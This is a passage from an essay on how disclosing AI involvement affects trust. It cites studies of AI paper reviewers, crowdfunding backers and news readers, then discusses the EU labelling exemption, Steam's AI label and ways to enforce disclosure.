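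Other audiences do distinguish between degrees of AI involvement. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that assess research papers and found no sign that they penalised disclosed AI assistance. Some of the systems penalised papers in which an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all of them penalised papers in which AI had done everything. As more venues use AI reviewers, an author's best strategy may depend on whether a person or an AI is reading the paper.

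Specific disclosures can also help. In *How to Disclose?* (2026), a study of crowdfunding, heavy AI involvement cut people's intention to back a project by 2.7 points, while a more explicit disclosure raised it by 1.6, mainly by making the creator seem more competent. But in the study by Prajod and colleagues, news readers' trust fell with detailed disclosures and not with one-line ones. Perhaps backers want to know that a creator has a plan, while news readers prefer not to think about how an article was made.

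There seems to be no direct evidence on how naming a responsible party affects trust. An experiment would need to give people the same report with "AI helped to write this", "a named surveyor checked this" or "this firm answers for any errors", and compare the loss of trust. The last two should probably reduce trust only a little, because surveyors signed their reports long before AI and signing one admits nothing embarrassing. The surveyor or firm would instead face consequences later if the report is wrong, which is a healthier incentive because a firm can reduce that risk by checking the work.

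The European Union exempts reviewed text from its AI label requirement. Perhaps unintentionally, this means that the more a publisher fears the label, the more it gains from reviewing its text. Unfortunately, it gains just as much from pretending to review the text if nobody checks.

It is also unclear whether the penalty would shrink if everyone had to disclose. Schilke and Reimann found the penalty whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and even when people already knew that AI was involved. But telling participants in an experiment that disclosure is mandatory is very different from having them work for a year among colleagues who all disclose. Schilke and Reimann's explanation implies that the penalty should fade as AI use becomes typical. The experiments on creative writing found no fading by June 2024, but that is early. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at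 work makes people trust you less* treats the question as open.

Steam would be a good place to look for an answer, since its AI label has gone from rare to common in under three years. Researchers could check whether labelled games still lose as many sales as they did when the label was rare, after allowing for changes in the games themselves.

A universal duty to disclose helps only if people obey it. When one author in 40 discloses, that author looks unusual even though AI use is common, and suffers a penalty that the other 39 avoid. Schilke and Reimann recommend either leaving disclosure voluntary or making it mandatory and enforcing it. They suggest enforcing it with AI detectors, but Glessmer doubts these would be reliable enough. Spot checks of retained drafts and logs would be slower, but much harder on anyone who had kept neither.
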